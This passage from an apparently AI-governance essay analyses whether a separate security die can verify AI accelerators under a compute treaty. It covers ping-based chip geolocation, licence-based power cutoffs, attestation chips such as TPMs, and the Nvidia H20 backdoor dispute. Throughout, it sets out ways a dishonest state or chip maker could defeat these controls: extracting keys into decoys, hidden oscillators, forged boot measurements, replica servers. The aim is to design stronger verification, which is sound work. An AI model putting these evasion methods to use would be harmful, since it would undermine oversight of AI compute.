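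When a chip is designed in one state and fabricated in another, as with Nvidia and TSMC, either the designer or the foundry could make it dishonest. The designer controls the layout and normally the firmware, while the foundry controls what the factory produces. To hide an operator's violations, a foundry would have to alter a design it may not fully understand, and the designer could detect the change with the Bochum method because it has the original layout. The foundry also has the layout but has no similar check on the designer, because a Trojan added during design would look like any other part of the layout.

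If the inspected state designs the chip and an ally of the verifying state makes it, the verifying state gains only limited assurance. Its ally can confirm that the silicon matches the layout, but neither state knows whether the layout does only what the designer claims, and the designer can still sign new firmware after the chips leave the factory. The operator has to worry about sabotage by the foreign foundry, although its own designers can look for it.

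### The H20 dispute

China's questioning of Nvidia shows that an operator's fear of foreign chips can affect policy. The H20 was a reduced version of Nvidia's AI chips, made for China to comply with US export limits. On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over concerns that the H20 could be tracked and turned off remotely (Fortune, 2025). The regulator asked Nvidia to explain the risk of backdoors and submit supporting material.

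The regulator's public argument relied on statements from the United States. Export Compliance Daily's *China Asks Nvidia to Explain Possible Security Risks of Exported H20 Chips* (2025) quotes the regulator as saying that US lawmakers wanted location tracking in exported chips, and that US experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technologies as "mature". Earlier that year Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist, had told Reuters that much of the technology for tracking chips was already built into Nvidia's products, and independent experts agreed. He also wanted rules to keep unlicensed chips from starting up.

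An Nvidia spokesperson denied the charge the same evening, saying the company's chips had no backdoors and gave nobody a way to access or control them remotely, according to Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*. The article adds that such a summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law. Nvidia's longer reply, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, argues that hidden controls would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and uses the Clipper chip as a warning. It compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake.

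Nvidia's denial may well be true, and the regulator's public statement gave no technical evidence against it. But Chinese buyers could not check the denial because the chip was closed. Nvidia was in a similar position to an inspected state whose declaration nobody can verify, except that the suspicion was about harm to the chip's operator.

In December 2025, months after the summons, Tu Xinquan, a trade scholar in Beijing, told China Daily that the security concerns were not baseless. At the start of 2026, China banned imports of the H200, a stronger Nvidia chip, for unclear reasons. BGR's *China Is Cracking Down On Nvidia Graphics Cards (For Good Reasons)* lists security, support for Chinese chipmakers and bargaining over trade among the possible explanations. Any of these would also have been a reason to question the H20 in public, so the dispute is better evidence that such suspicions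 are politically useful than of how strongly Chinese officials hold them.

Meanwhile, the United States moved closer to the controls that China had objected to. In July 2026, Beijing criticised a plan to put three export-control measures into the annual US defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Foster's Chip Security Act, which would require location checks, is among the bills under consideration. The US chip industry's trade association called the Act's tracking rules "potentially infeasible" in March. In November, however, MIT Technology Review reported Foster as saying that Nvidia staff had privately told him chip tracking was feasible (Newsroom America, 2026, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports*). Nvidia did not comment. Foster also plans a stricter bill under which an advanced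 chip would need a verified licence before it could connect.

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia made its Fleet Intelligence tool compulsory for companies outside the United States that rent out its chips. Customers use it to prove the identity and location of their chips for audits by the US Commerce Department, and it already covers more than 100,000 chips. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Bloomberg's description of the programme as a shift from the company's earlier opposition to tighter controls. Customers know they are using the tool, so it is not a backdoor, and Nvidia's 2025 reply objected to controls that work without the user's knowledge and consent. But the programme gives a Chinese official who doubted Nvidia's independence in 2025 more reason to doubt it.

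A treaty that used expiring licences would require China to accept a remote off-switch much like the one it complained about. This one would at least be public, and China would have inspected the security die that controls it. But inspecting the security die could not rule out a second off-switch hidden in an American compute die.

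## Can the security die still prove that a chip exists and where it is?

The first sample claim, that each registered chip exists and is in its declared country, depends less on the compute die than the other six do. The security die can support it using only its own key, even if the compute die carries every message. But this locates the security die, not the compute die that the treaty is about.

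### Answering a challenge

Suppose the verifying state wants to check on one registered accelerator. Its server picks a long random number, called a challenge, and sends it to the data centre. The challenge reaches the security die through the host and, in the simplest arrangement, the compute die. The security die signs the number with its secret key and returns the signature by the same route. The server then checks the signature against the public key listed for that accelerator.

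Because the number is fresh, a valid signature shows that a device holding the key was switched on and reachable after the server sent the challenge. If the key has never left the audited die, that die must have answered. A state that gets valid answers under 16,000 different keys has therefore counted 16,000 security dies. It learns nothing about chips missing from the registry, because it has no keys for them.

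### From delay to distance

The time the answer takes also limits how far away the security die can be. Let t be the time between sending the challenge and receiving the answer, and d the distance to the die. The signal has to cover d twice and can't travel faster than light, so 2d ≤ ct, or

d ≤ ct / 2

where c, the speed of light, is about 300 km per millisecond. An answer that arrives after 1 millisecond came from at most 150 km away. Light travels through ordinary optical fibre at roughly two-thirds of that speed, so the limit falls to about 100 km if the whole route is fibre.

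The server, called a "landmark", has to be at a known position. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early proposal for this method from the US think tank IAPS, describes it as much less precise than GPS but harder to fake.

Several landmarks locate the die more precisely than one, because each reply time limits the die to a circle around that landmark, and the die must lie where all the circles overlap. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, tried this on a rented Nvidia B200, using 169 internet measurement probes around the world. The fastest reply took 0.79 milliseconds, which puts the machine within 79 km of that probe at fibre speed. They discarded one probe whose reply was impossibly fast for its registered position. The other 168 placed the machine within 44 km of the data centre its provider had named, and ruled out all 11 decoy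 sites.

A treaty should use the speed of light in a vacuum, because a state could build a radio link faster than fibre. This raises the 79 km figure to about 118 km. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, warn that fast private connections can make a chip appear to be somewhere else. This works against schemes that estimate distance from typical internet delays, which a fast line can beat, but not against a limit based on the speed of light.

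The security die's own working time also counts towards t. If signing takes 5 milliseconds, the limit grows by 750 km. To avoid this, the die can choose a secret number in advance and reply at once with a short code computed from that number and the challenge. It can reveal the secret number and sign the whole exchange afterwards, so the server only has to time the short code. A delay of one microsecond in that reply adds 150 metres.

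The same arithmetic applies when the compute die is hostile. The compute die can delay, reroute or drop messages, but the security die can't answer a challenge before receiving it. Interference can therefore make the security die look farther away than it is, but never nearer, so the upper limit on its distance still holds.

That limit shows which country the die is in only if the circle around the landmark doesn't reach into another country. A 150 km circle fits easily inside a large country, but nowhere on Singapore's main island is more than about 25 km from Malaysia. To rule Malaysia out, an answer would have to arrive within about 0.17 milliseconds, even with the landmark in the best possible place.

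### Late answers and missing answers

A compute die that delays the answer by 40 milliseconds adds 6,000 km to the distance limit, which makes the limit useless. The delay isn't evidence that the chip has moved, because congested networks and indirect routes also slow messages. In another of Alpay and Alpay's measurements, for a machine said to be in Sofia, the smallest circle had a radius of 3,168 km, and the timings were consistent with both Sofia and Reykjavik.

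The remedy for honest delays is to place landmarks close to the chips. In a large country, many landmarks would have to be on the inspected state's own territory, and the verifying state would have to protect them there, because anyone who controls a landmark can falsify its timings. Embassies could perhaps host a few. The servers themselves are cheap. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that a landmark network for export controls would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, plus less than $1 million to develop the firmware.

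If no answer arrives, the chip may be broken, switched off, in a warehouse or on a ship. The compute die may also have dropped the message, or the operator may have moved the chip and disconnected it. Avellar and Grunewald single out shipping and storage as times when a chip can't be checked this way, since it can answer only once someone has installed and connected it.

Ordinary failure rates give some idea of how many chips to expect to go silent. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs at a US supercomputing centre, where technicians replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, about 450 chips in a registry of 100,000 accelerators would be replaced each year. A state could hide a few hundred diverted chips among these failures if it only had to declare that they had failed, but not if it had to hand over each dead package.

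Avellar and Grunewald suggest a similar check for working chips, in which inspectors pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to deliver those chips to a nearby embassy or consulate. The short deadline makes it hard to bring a chip back from abroad. A treaty could use the same procedure whenever a chip's responses were late or missing, and treat persistent failure to deliver as a violation.

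### Locating a key and locating a compute die

*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) describes how an operator could defeat the timing method without delaying anything. The operator extracts the secret key from a chip and puts it into a decoy, which answers challenges while the real chip works elsewhere. The paper names focused ion beams and laser scanning microscopes as possible extraction tools. A security die built to resist tampering would make the extraction harder.

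If the security die is separate, the operator may be able to hide the compute die's location without extracting the key. The security die could stay in the declared country on a small circuit board, with power and a network connection, while the compute die runs in another country. The signatures would still be genuine, and the distances measured to the security die would still be correct.

How the two dies are joined matters as much as the security die's key. Separating them after manufacture without ruining either would be difficult, and an enclosure that erases the key when opened would make it harder. But a state that controls the packaging plant doesn't need to separate them. It can mount an audited security die next to a defective compute die, register the result as an accelerator, and put a working compute die in a package that it never registers. To prevent this, inspectors would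 have to watch the packaging line and count the compute dies as well as the security dies.

The security die could also test the compute die by sending it a challenge over the wires between them. The same distance formula applies, so a reply within 100 nanoseconds must have come from within 15 metres. This would rule out a compute die in another country, but only if no other device could give the right reply. If the reply depends on a key stored in the compute die, a dishonest manufacturer could copy that key into a small, cheap chip and put the chip in the compute die's place.

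Tee and Happel want to replace the key with a physical fingerprint of the silicon that does the computing. Their program makes the GPU's processing units race to increase a shared counter and records the order in which they do so. Tiny manufacturing differences give each GPU its own pattern. A random seed changes the details of the race, so an operator can't reuse an old result. The verifier would record each GPU's patterns for many seeds before the GPU is sold and later use each seed only once.

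They tested the program on 24 rented H200s. A single run identified the right GPU 98.8% of the time, and taking the better match of two runs raised this to 100%. They have yet to show that the patterns survive ageing, transport and changes in temperature, or that nobody can simulate a GPU well enough to predict them. Under a treaty, such a simulation is harder to rule out, because the inspected state may have designed the GPU.

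The program is also far too slow to locate the GPU precisely. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds. An operator who found a way to run it 1% faster would gain 29 milliseconds, enough to move the GPU more than 4,000 km without the answer arriving late. Timing it from the neighbouring security die wouldn't help, since the operator could use the same 29 milliseconds to forward the seed to a GPU abroad.

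Alpay and Alpay argue that joining a fingerprint to the location measurements closes this gap. Their fingerprint comes from small differences in how quickly each part of a GPU reaches its memory, and it barely changed over six hours at full load. In their location test, however, the timed replies came from an open network port on the host, while a separate program on the GPU took the fingerprint. The certificate links the two records but doesn't show that they came from the same place. A host in the declared country could answer the network probes itself and send the fingerprint program to a GPU elsewhere.

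Physical inspection avoids the timing problem, but inspectors have to do more than count servers. In a US criminal case that Avellar and Grunewald recount, three men linked to the server maker Super Micro allegedly shipped servers to China and set out non-working replicas with serial-number stickers for inspectors to find. Avellar and Grunewald recommend confirming a chip by powering it on and checking its response to a cryptographic challenge. That would expose an empty replica, but a replica containing a working security die would pass. Inspectors would also need to unplug the accelerator's outside connections and give it a calculation that only a working compute die could finish in the time allowed.

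### Who holds the key today?

Current efforts to locate AI chips focus on smuggling. *Tracking AI Chips*, a 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), considers five categories of methods and requires a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. It finds that only physical inspection and delay-based geolocation, which CSET calls ping-based location verification, meet all four criteria. Jacob Feldgoise, a co-author of the report, summarised the findings in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an interview with Tavenner (2026).

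CSET then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the costs of those two methods. Physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any of them. Feldgoise still recommends inspections as a supplement, and he expects location checks mainly to produce leads and make smuggling more expensive. A treaty needs a higher standard than this because an inspected state may control the manufacturer, the data centre and the networks around it, whereas a smuggler usually has to deceive a manufacturer and an export agency.

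In the ping-based schemes that Tee and Happel describe, the key is on the GPU, as part of Nvidia's Confidential Compute security features. Using such a scheme in a treaty would mean trusting the compute die. Tee and Happel add that Nvidia did not design these features to withstand advanced attacks by someone with physical access to the chip.

Nvidia's location software, which Avellar and Grunewald expect to appear first on Blackwell chips, measures the delay between a chip and servers run by Nvidia. The software relies on the chip's built-in attestation features, so the key is again on the compute die. Nvidia would be responsible for both the chip that holds the key and the servers that time its responses. The US government may accept that for exports, but China would have little reason to accept it in a treaty.

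Moving the key to an audited security die and the landmarks to the verifying state would remove both objections. Scher and Thiergart expect that adding location checks to a finished flexHEG processor would be easy and take less than a year. They also suggest that a strong flexHEG would make these checks unnecessary, because the chip would follow the rules anywhere. But if the compute die is not trusted, nobody can count on the chip to follow the rules, and inspectors still need to know where to find it.

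The US Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have some mechanism for showing that nobody has diverted them, but it leaves open which component provides it. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists on-site audits, certification by US companies and pings to a trusted landmark among the options. For pings, it specifies only "secure software or firmware enabled mechanisms". On today's Nvidia chips, these would probably use the key on the GPU.

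The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version of the bill unanimously in March 2026. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that this version gives the Commerce Department a year to impose the requirement, up from 180 days in the original, and calls for "periodic" audits without requiring surprise visits. However, if a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be, companies would have to report the failure after a reasonable time for repairs. The bill also lets the department keep a record of every exported chip's location and user. Rehman would make this record compulsory because a later treaty could use it.

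The bill would not give Washington the off-switch that China complained about in the H20 dispute. *The Chip Security Act*, a Center for AI Safety page campaigning for the bill, quotes a clause under which nothing in the bill requires "a kill switch or geofencing mechanism".

As of 5 December 2026 the bill was not yet law, but it was still one of the three chip measures being considered for the annual defence bill, which Congress reliably passes. On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the chip measures for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Two days later McGuire (2026) judged in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that Congress would probably pass three export-control measures by the end of the year.

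## Can the security die stop a compute die that ignores its commands?

The second sample claim is that the chip stops working when its licence expires. The security die can check the licence's signature and tell when it has expired by itself. Stopping the compute die is harder, because its maker may have designed it to ignore commands. The security die therefore has to control something that the compute die can't run without. Electrical power is the best candidate, and a secret key is much weaker than it looks.

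### How a licence runs out

O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, divide a licensing scheme into the licence, a meter that measures how much of it the operator has used, and a throttling action that limits the chip afterwards. The licence check and the meter can both sit on the security die. A renewal could go like this:

1. The security die generates a random number, and the operator passes it to the verifying state.
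2. The verifying state signs a message containing that number, the die's serial number and a duration, say 30 days.
3. The security die checks the signature against a public key built into its circuits. If the signature is valid, it adds 30 days to its allowance.
4. The allowance counts down on the security die's own clock. At zero, the security die stops the compute die.

The random number prevents the operator from using a licence twice, and the serial number ties it to one chip. The allowance also resets to zero whenever the security die loses power, so the operator can't pause the countdown by switching it off. But every power cut then requires a new licence. Petrie and Aarne note that Meta's training of Llama 3 was interrupted 466 times in 54 days. Not all of those interruptions would have cut a chip's power, but an operator of that size would often need new licences.

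The operator can deliver a licence by any route, including a storage device carried in by hand, so the chips don't need an internet connection. If no data may leave the data centre, the operator could use numbered licences instead of random numbers. The security die would store the last number it accepted and reject any licence whose number wasn't higher. Licences could then arrive through a data diode, a device that lets data through in only one direction. But an operator who left chips switched off for months might save up unused licences, unless each one also had a calendar date.

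The meter should measure something that the security die can observe directly. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes licences that allow a certain number of operations, as a "pause button" for AI development. An operation count is a poor choice here because it would come from the untrusted compute die, as in the June example. The security die can measure time on its own, and it could also measure energy if it had its own sensor on the compute die's power supply.

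Expiring licences would also help with the chips that stop responding to location checks. Aarne and Petrie worry that a government could make some of its chips "go missing" and plausibly deny having hidden them. If each chip had its own licence, the verifying state could refuse to renew the licences of any chips that inspectors couldn't find. The missing chips would then be useful only until their licences ran out, if expiry really stopped them.

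If the inspected state could sign licences alone, it would renew its own. Each licence therefore needs the verifying state's signature, which lets that state shut down its rival's chips by withholding it. Petrie and colleagues suggest requiring signatures from all or a majority of a group of governments. A majority rule would remove any single state's veto, but the other governments could then outvote the verifying state. Ansari expects many states to reject any arrangement that concentrates this power, and finds that nobody has yet designed a shared arrangement in detail.

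### Commands that the compute die has to carry out

The controls below differ in how much they rely on the compute die.

| Control | What it needs from the compute die | How a dishonest die could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Stop or slow-down command | Circuits or firmware that carry it out | Ignore it, or comply only during tests |
| Withheld firmware key | No saved copy of the key or firmware | Keep a copy from an earlier licence |
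| Withheld clock signal | No other source of timing | Use a hidden oscillator |
| Withheld input data | No other way in for data | Use data already in memory, or another link |
| Withheld power | Nothing, if there is no other supply | None without outside help |
| Antifuses inside the die | A design that fails once they are triggered | Work regardless of their state |
| Destructive circuit outside the die | Ordinary vulnerability to heat or high voltage | Extra protection against surges |

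*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma, Forzani and colleagues, 2026) describes an elaborate version of the slow-down command, in which circuits reduce the cache and memory bandwidth available to an AI model while it runs. In simulations of an Nvidia A100, cutting a single resource to one-eighth lowered performance by up to 80%. The circuits would add fewer than about 10,000 flip-flops (one-bit storage cells), which is negligible for a chip this size.

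The design is meant to restrain an AI model or a person who has taken over the software, and it assumes that neither can alter the chip's hardware. It could also work against dishonest firmware if the security die's signal reached the throttling circuits over a wire that no firmware could affect. But a dishonest maker could include the circuits and leave them disconnected, or add a dormant trigger that turns them off after testing.

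Ansari describes a similar RAND proposal, in which an unlicensed GPU drops to 1% of its normal performance. Intel already sells licences that unlock features in chips its customers own. But Intel designs those chips and wants the locks to hold. Under a treaty, the chip's designer may be on the operator's side.

### Cutting the power

Suppose instead that the compute die gets its power through a regulator that stays on only while the security die sends it an "on" signal. When the licence expires, the signal stops and the compute die loses power, whatever its maker designed it to do. Blocking the signal also turns the chip off, so an operator can't keep it running that way, as they could by blocking a stop command.

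The arrangement also makes some attacks on the security die self-defeating. If the compute die overheats the security die until the security die fails, the "on" signal stops and the compute die shuts down too.

To cut power to the compute die, the security die only has to control the voltage regulator. A small security die couldn't carry the current itself, because a B200 can use about 1,200 watts, which at roughly one volt is more than 1,000 amperes. Processors normally set the voltage their regulators supply, so the on-off switch must be separate from anything the compute die can adjust. Otherwise the compute die might be able to keep the regulator on.

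With a separate switch, the compute die can't restore its own power, but the operator still could, by feeding the regulator a fake "on" signal or soldering a power line around it. On an ordinary circuit board, a skilled technician could probably do either. The regulator should therefore be inside the package, protected by an enclosure that detects tampering. Inspectors would also have to check the package wiring for a second power line. Claim 2 can then hold even with an untrusted compute die, as long as the regulator, wiring and enclosure are sound.

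Power control could also allow a milder penalty than a complete shutdown. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a chip without a valid licence could revert to a "baseline ruleset" that still allows some safe uses. The security die can't enforce such rules on a compute die that ignores its commands, but it can limit how long that die is on, and about 14 minutes a day would match RAND's 1%.

Withholding the clock signal is less reliable because the compute die could generate its own. A ring oscillator, a loop of logic gates that keeps switching back and forth, needs very few transistors, so a maker could easily hide one in a die with 80 billion. It would be less steady than an external clock and might cause problems on fast links, but the arithmetic units could still run.

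Withholding input data takes effect slowly if the compute die already has a model and training data in memory, and it requires the security die to control every link into the compute die.

### Why a withheld key is weak

Petrie and Aarne consider encrypting the accelerator's firmware with a key that is lost if anyone opens the enclosure. A treaty could apply the same idea to licences by having the security die release the key only while a licence is valid. Without the key, the compute die couldn't read its firmware, so it couldn't start.

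But the compute die must decrypt the firmware to run. When it receives the key at the start of the first licence, a dishonest die can save a copy of the key or the decrypted firmware. Withholding the key when the licence expires won't stop that die, which can keep running without being sent the key again as long as it has power.

Changing the key for each licence or giving each chip its own key doesn't help, because every key unlocks the same firmware. Petrie and Aarne point out that a sophisticated attacker needs to obtain the firmware only once to unlock all its devices, and that one rogue employee of the manufacturer could leak it. If the inspected state's own company wrote the firmware, the state could get it without a leak.

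The protected data could instead differ from chip to chip. Fast data links rely on calibration settings, and O'Gara and colleagues mention deleting these as a way to deactivate a chip. Settings copied from one chip might not work in another, but an untrusted compute die could still save its own settings, and anyone with the manufacturer's tuning procedure could work them out again.

A key is more useful if it never leaves the security die. The security die could use it to decrypt incoming data and pass on only what the licence allows, but it would then have to process all that traffic at full speed.

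### Thousands of switches inside the compute die

If a single switch controls the compute die's power, an attacker has only that switch to defeat. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) instead proposes building thousands of independent "security blocks" into the accelerator die. Each block would control a small but essential operation, such as adding numbers or directing data left or right.

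Each block runs its own version of the licence procedure. The block's allowance starts at zero when the chip powers on, rises when the block receives a valid licence and falls by one with each operation. When the allowance is zero, the block stops doing its part of the work, and the chip's calculations go wrong. The blocks store only public keys, so an attacker has no secret to extract.

Petrie's main argument is that an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the essential circuits beside them, whereas attackers usually have to succeed only once. This would take thousands of precise edits per chip, and the features on advanced chips are smaller than most common circuit-editing tools can resolve.

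Ten thousand blocks would use about 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the number in an H100. Each block would need just under 40,000, because checking a signature requires about 9,000 logic gates. Petrie would also mix several designs, including some that use no cryptography, so that one flaw couldn't unlock the whole chip.

Embedded blocks are also harder to leave out, because they are part of the compute die itself. Someone who diverts a die before packaging gets one without the external power switch but with the embedded blocks.

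All of this helps against someone who attacks a finished chip, but not against its designer. A single signal hidden in the layout could make all 10,000 blocks accept their licences as valid. The designer could also add computing circuits that no block controls.

Petrie recognises both dangers. He proposes auditing the layout to check that every path for data and computation passes through several blocks, and taking apart and imaging a sample of the finished chips. But the maker of a closed compute die would refuse to share the layout, and current imaging methods couldn't cover the whole chip. Petrie also designs mainly for a different threat, a secret private project with perhaps a billion dollars that wants to unlock at least 10,000 chips. He treats a state that may have helped design the chips as a more "ambitious" case.

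The blocks are therefore most useful to a verifying state whose own companies designed the chip. They would give China little assurance if it were checking Nvidia chips in the United States.

Petrie also suggests putting some blocks in the logic layers of the HBM stacks. A memory stack that stopped working without a licence would leave the compute die with only its small on-chip memory, too little to train a large model. The verifying state would then have to trust the memory maker or inspect the memory stacks as well.

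### Destroying the chip

An enclosure has to do more than record tampering if a state is willing to break the treaty openly. Petrie and Aarne describe several ways an enclosure could permanently disable the accelerator.

Antifuses are memory cells that start out disconnected and connect permanently when they receive a high voltage. A designer could scatter thousands or millions of them through the compute die and make the die work only while they are in the correct pattern. If someone broke into the enclosure, a high voltage would change the pattern. Petrie and Aarne consider this highly effective, but it depends on the compute die's design. A dishonest maker could include the antifuses but build the die to work regardless of their pattern. The die could even appear dead after a test and restart on a secret signal.

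A destructive circuit outside the die relies much less on the maker. Capacitors in the enclosure could charge during normal use, then discharge into critical parts of the chip. Manufacturers could add this to existing designs without changing the compute die. A more experimental option is nanothermite, a thin layer of reactive particles on the chip's surface that burns intensely after a small electrical pulse.

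A maker might add stronger protection against voltage surges, but inspectors could check that the destructive circuit still works by triggering it on a random sample of accelerators and examining the remains. They can see that a die's circuits have melted without knowing its design, and a secret signal can't restart melted circuits.

Destruction is a suitable response to tampering, but not to an expired licence. A licence might lapse because of a lost connection or a slow official, and the operator should be able to switch the chip back on afterwards. Even when used only for tampering, destruction would make false alarms expensive. With 100,000 accelerators and a yearly false-alarm rate of one in 1,000, the enclosures would destroy about 100 working accelerators a year.

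The sensors also need a battery, because otherwise an attacker could disconnect the accelerator and open it while the sensors were off. Some enclosures avoid this by deriving a secret key from their own physical properties, so that opening them destroys the key. This protects the security die's signing key well, but it stops the compute die only if that die needs the lost key to run, and a dishonest one may not.

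### Covert cheating and open breakout

A covert cheat has to keep using a chip after its licence expires without anyone noticing. Bypassing a power switch involves opening the package, which inspectors may later discover. Electricity use could also reveal the cheating. At full power, 16,000 B200s consume about 19 megawatts, and Scher and Thiergart suggest monitoring power use to confirm that a data centre is really off. A switch that is hard to bypass without leaving marks may therefore be enough against a covert cheat.

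A state that breaks out openly doesn't care whether it leaves signs of tampering. Petrie and Aarne think state attackers could probably defeat the best current enclosures, although the cost per device is hard to estimate.

The effort needed to unlock each chip determines how long the lock delays an attacker. Suppose a state wants to unlock 100,000 accelerators. If each one takes two hours of soldering, 500 technicians could finish in 50 eight-hour days. If each one takes two days on a specialised circuit-editing machine, 100 machines running continuously would need about five and a half years. A circuit that ruined the chip after a failed attempt would slow both methods. But if the only barrier is a command or a set of embedded blocks, and the maker has hidden an override, the state could unlock every chip in minutes.

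None of these designs is ready. Ansari considers hardware off-switches technically plausible but still without working prototypes, and Scher and Thiergart expect that manufacturers would have to harden the chips during production. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a state that makes its own chips could gradually leave the agreement by producing new ones without the controls.

Even with a perfect switch, a state that broke out could keep computing until its licences expired. If the state broke out just after a 30-day renewal, 16,000 chips running at 10^15 operations per second could perform about 4 × 10^25 operations before stopping, well under the 10^26 limit in claim 5. A cluster of 100,000 chips would pass that limit in less than 12 days. Its licences would have to last only about a week, leaving the operator little time to restore a broken connection before the chips shut down.

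## Can the security die trust what the compute die reports about itself?

The third sample claim is that the chip runs approved firmware and clears its memory between jobs. The power switch from claim 2 can't show which firmware is running, because altered firmware runs on the same power as the approved version. The security die needs information about the compute die's internal state, and most of it comes from the compute die itself. But the security die can test memory clearing without trusting the compute die.

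### From origin to signature

Inspectors might want four kinds of evidence: a firmware fingerprint, a performance counter, a list of the programs that ran and a memory snapshot. In the simplest arrangement, the compute die can change any of these before the security die signs it.

The firmware fingerprint is a hash, a short number calculated from the firmware using a public formula. Changing even one bit of the firmware changes the hash. Start-up code on the compute die reads the firmware, computes the hash and sends it to the security die to sign. Altered start-up code can skip the calculation and send the hash of the approved version, which anyone with a copy of that version can compute. The verifying state's random number doesn't prevent this, because it shows only that the signature is recent.

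A performance counter is a circuit that counts events, such as instructions finished by the arithmetic units. Firmware reads the total and passes it on. A dishonest maker could leave half the arithmetic units unconnected to the counter. Firmware could also falsify the total by dividing it by nine, which would roughly reproduce the false figure in the June example. Power readings from outside the compute die might expose such a large discrepancy.

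The programs that run on an accelerator are called kernels, and they normally arrive from the host over PCIe. A security die on that path could hash each kernel itself instead of relying on a list from the compute die. Petrie and Aarne estimate that an accelerator runs about 10 kernels a second and that describing each one takes 1 kilobyte, which adds up to about 26 gigabytes a month. The security die could keep a single running hash of these records while the operator stores the full log. But the log would show only what the compute die received. The compute die could still ignore a kernel or run another one that was already in its memory.

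A memory snapshot can reveal the most. In a scheme that Petrie and Aarne describe, the hardware records hashes of the memory at random moments. The developer later gives auditors the full snapshots, along with the code and data that explain how one led to the next. The auditors can confirm that the snapshots match the hashes, but the compute die supplied the data that was hashed. Suppose the compute die has 192 GB of memory and uses 150 GB for a forbidden model and 42 GB for a small permitted job. It could answer every request with the permitted job's data and zeros for the other 150 GB.

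Petrie and Aarne suggest combining several independent sources of data, because an attacker would have to falsify all of them. This is a good defence against someone who can tamper with only one measurement. It is weaker against a compute die that falsifies its own reports, because it can base the counter, the hash and the snapshot on the same fictitious job.

### The Trusted Platform Module

Many PCs contain a small security chip with the same limitation, the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which stores keys and signs a record of the software that started the computer. TU Dresden's lecture slides *Trusted Computing* emphasise that TPMs are passive devices, so a TPM receives measurements only when the main processor sends them.

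MITRE's *TPM Boot Integrity* outlines the procedure. The boot block, a small part of the PC's start-up firmware, measures the other firmware, and the TPM stores the results in special registers. When a remote party asks for a report, the TPM signs the register values. Software can't overwrite these registers freely. It can only add a measurement m, and the TPM then replaces the old value R with

R′ = H(R ‖ m)

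where H is a hash function and ‖ means joining two numbers end to end. If honest code measures a malicious program before starting it, the program can't remove that measurement afterwards. It would have to find a new measurement that turned the register back into the expected value, which is practically impossible.

Trust in every later measurement therefore depends on the code that takes the first one. *Measured Boot*, part of the documentation for the open-source start-up firmware coreboot, calls this code the Core Root of Trust for Measurement. In its usual configuration, coreboot keeps the earliest measurements in an event log until the TPM is ready to receive them.

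In *BIOS Chronomancy*, Butterworth, Kallenberg and colleagues changed 51 bytes of the measuring code on a Dell Latitude E6400 laptop so that it sent the TPM a forged measurement showing that the firmware was clean. Another piece of their malware survived attempts to replace the infected firmware with a clean copy. They considered the forgery attack broadly applicable because, in every system they had seen, the first measuring code was in firmware that an attacker could change.

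The laptop was supposed to accept only signed firmware updates, but the researchers found a flaw that let them bypass this rule. In a talk about the work, Butterworth (2013) called the TPM's signed report "the root of misplaced trust". The TPM had worked correctly, like the security die in the June example.

### Reading the firmware before it runs

A security chip can avoid this weakness by reading the firmware itself. Google's *Titan hardware chip* describes a chip that sits between a processor and the flash memory that stores the processor's start-up firmware. When the power comes on, Titan holds the processor in reset, where it can't run any code, while Titan checks its own memory and firmware. Titan then reads and verifies the processor's firmware before letting the processor start. Google says Titan can also protect an AI accelerator in this way.

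Microsoft's Cerberus chip intercepts a processor's access to its flash memory, according to Data Center Knowledge's *Microsoft Designing Open Source Data Center Security Chip*. Microsoft's *Project Cerberus* states that the chip compares the firmware with a list of authorised versions. A central service then determines whether the server can join Microsoft's cloud.

A security die that did the same for a compute die would catch a 51-byte change to the firmware in flash. It could then sign a statement that it had checked this firmware and released the compute die from reset. The statement wouldn't prove that the compute die runs the approved firmware, because the die might read that firmware, discard it and run a hidden version. Storing a 1-megabyte hidden version in permanent memory would take about 8 million transistors at one per bit, or 0.01% of the number in an H100. A die that loaded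 the approved firmware and then changed 51 bytes of it would need to store only about 400 bits.

In Google's design, the processor can itself measure the firmware that loads later and send the results to Titan, so Titan again depends on the processor's reports.

In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) traced how Nvidia's H100 GPU starts up. In some systems, an external security chip checks the firmware of the GPU's Foundation Security Processor. But the firmware for the processor that manages the rest of the GPU comes with the driver software and loads from the host's memory, so a security die that watched only the flash memory would miss it. The Foundation Security Processor, which is inside the GPU, checks the signature on that firmware.

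Google also warns that attackers can bypass an external security chip by tampering with its slow connection to the flash memory. Google's solution is to build Caliptra, the open design that a treaty could also start from, into the processor's silicon. This suits a company that trusts its processors, but under a treaty it would move the measuring circuit back onto the closed compute die. Putting the flash memory and its wiring inside the sealed package, next to the security die, would be better.

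### What GPUs attest today

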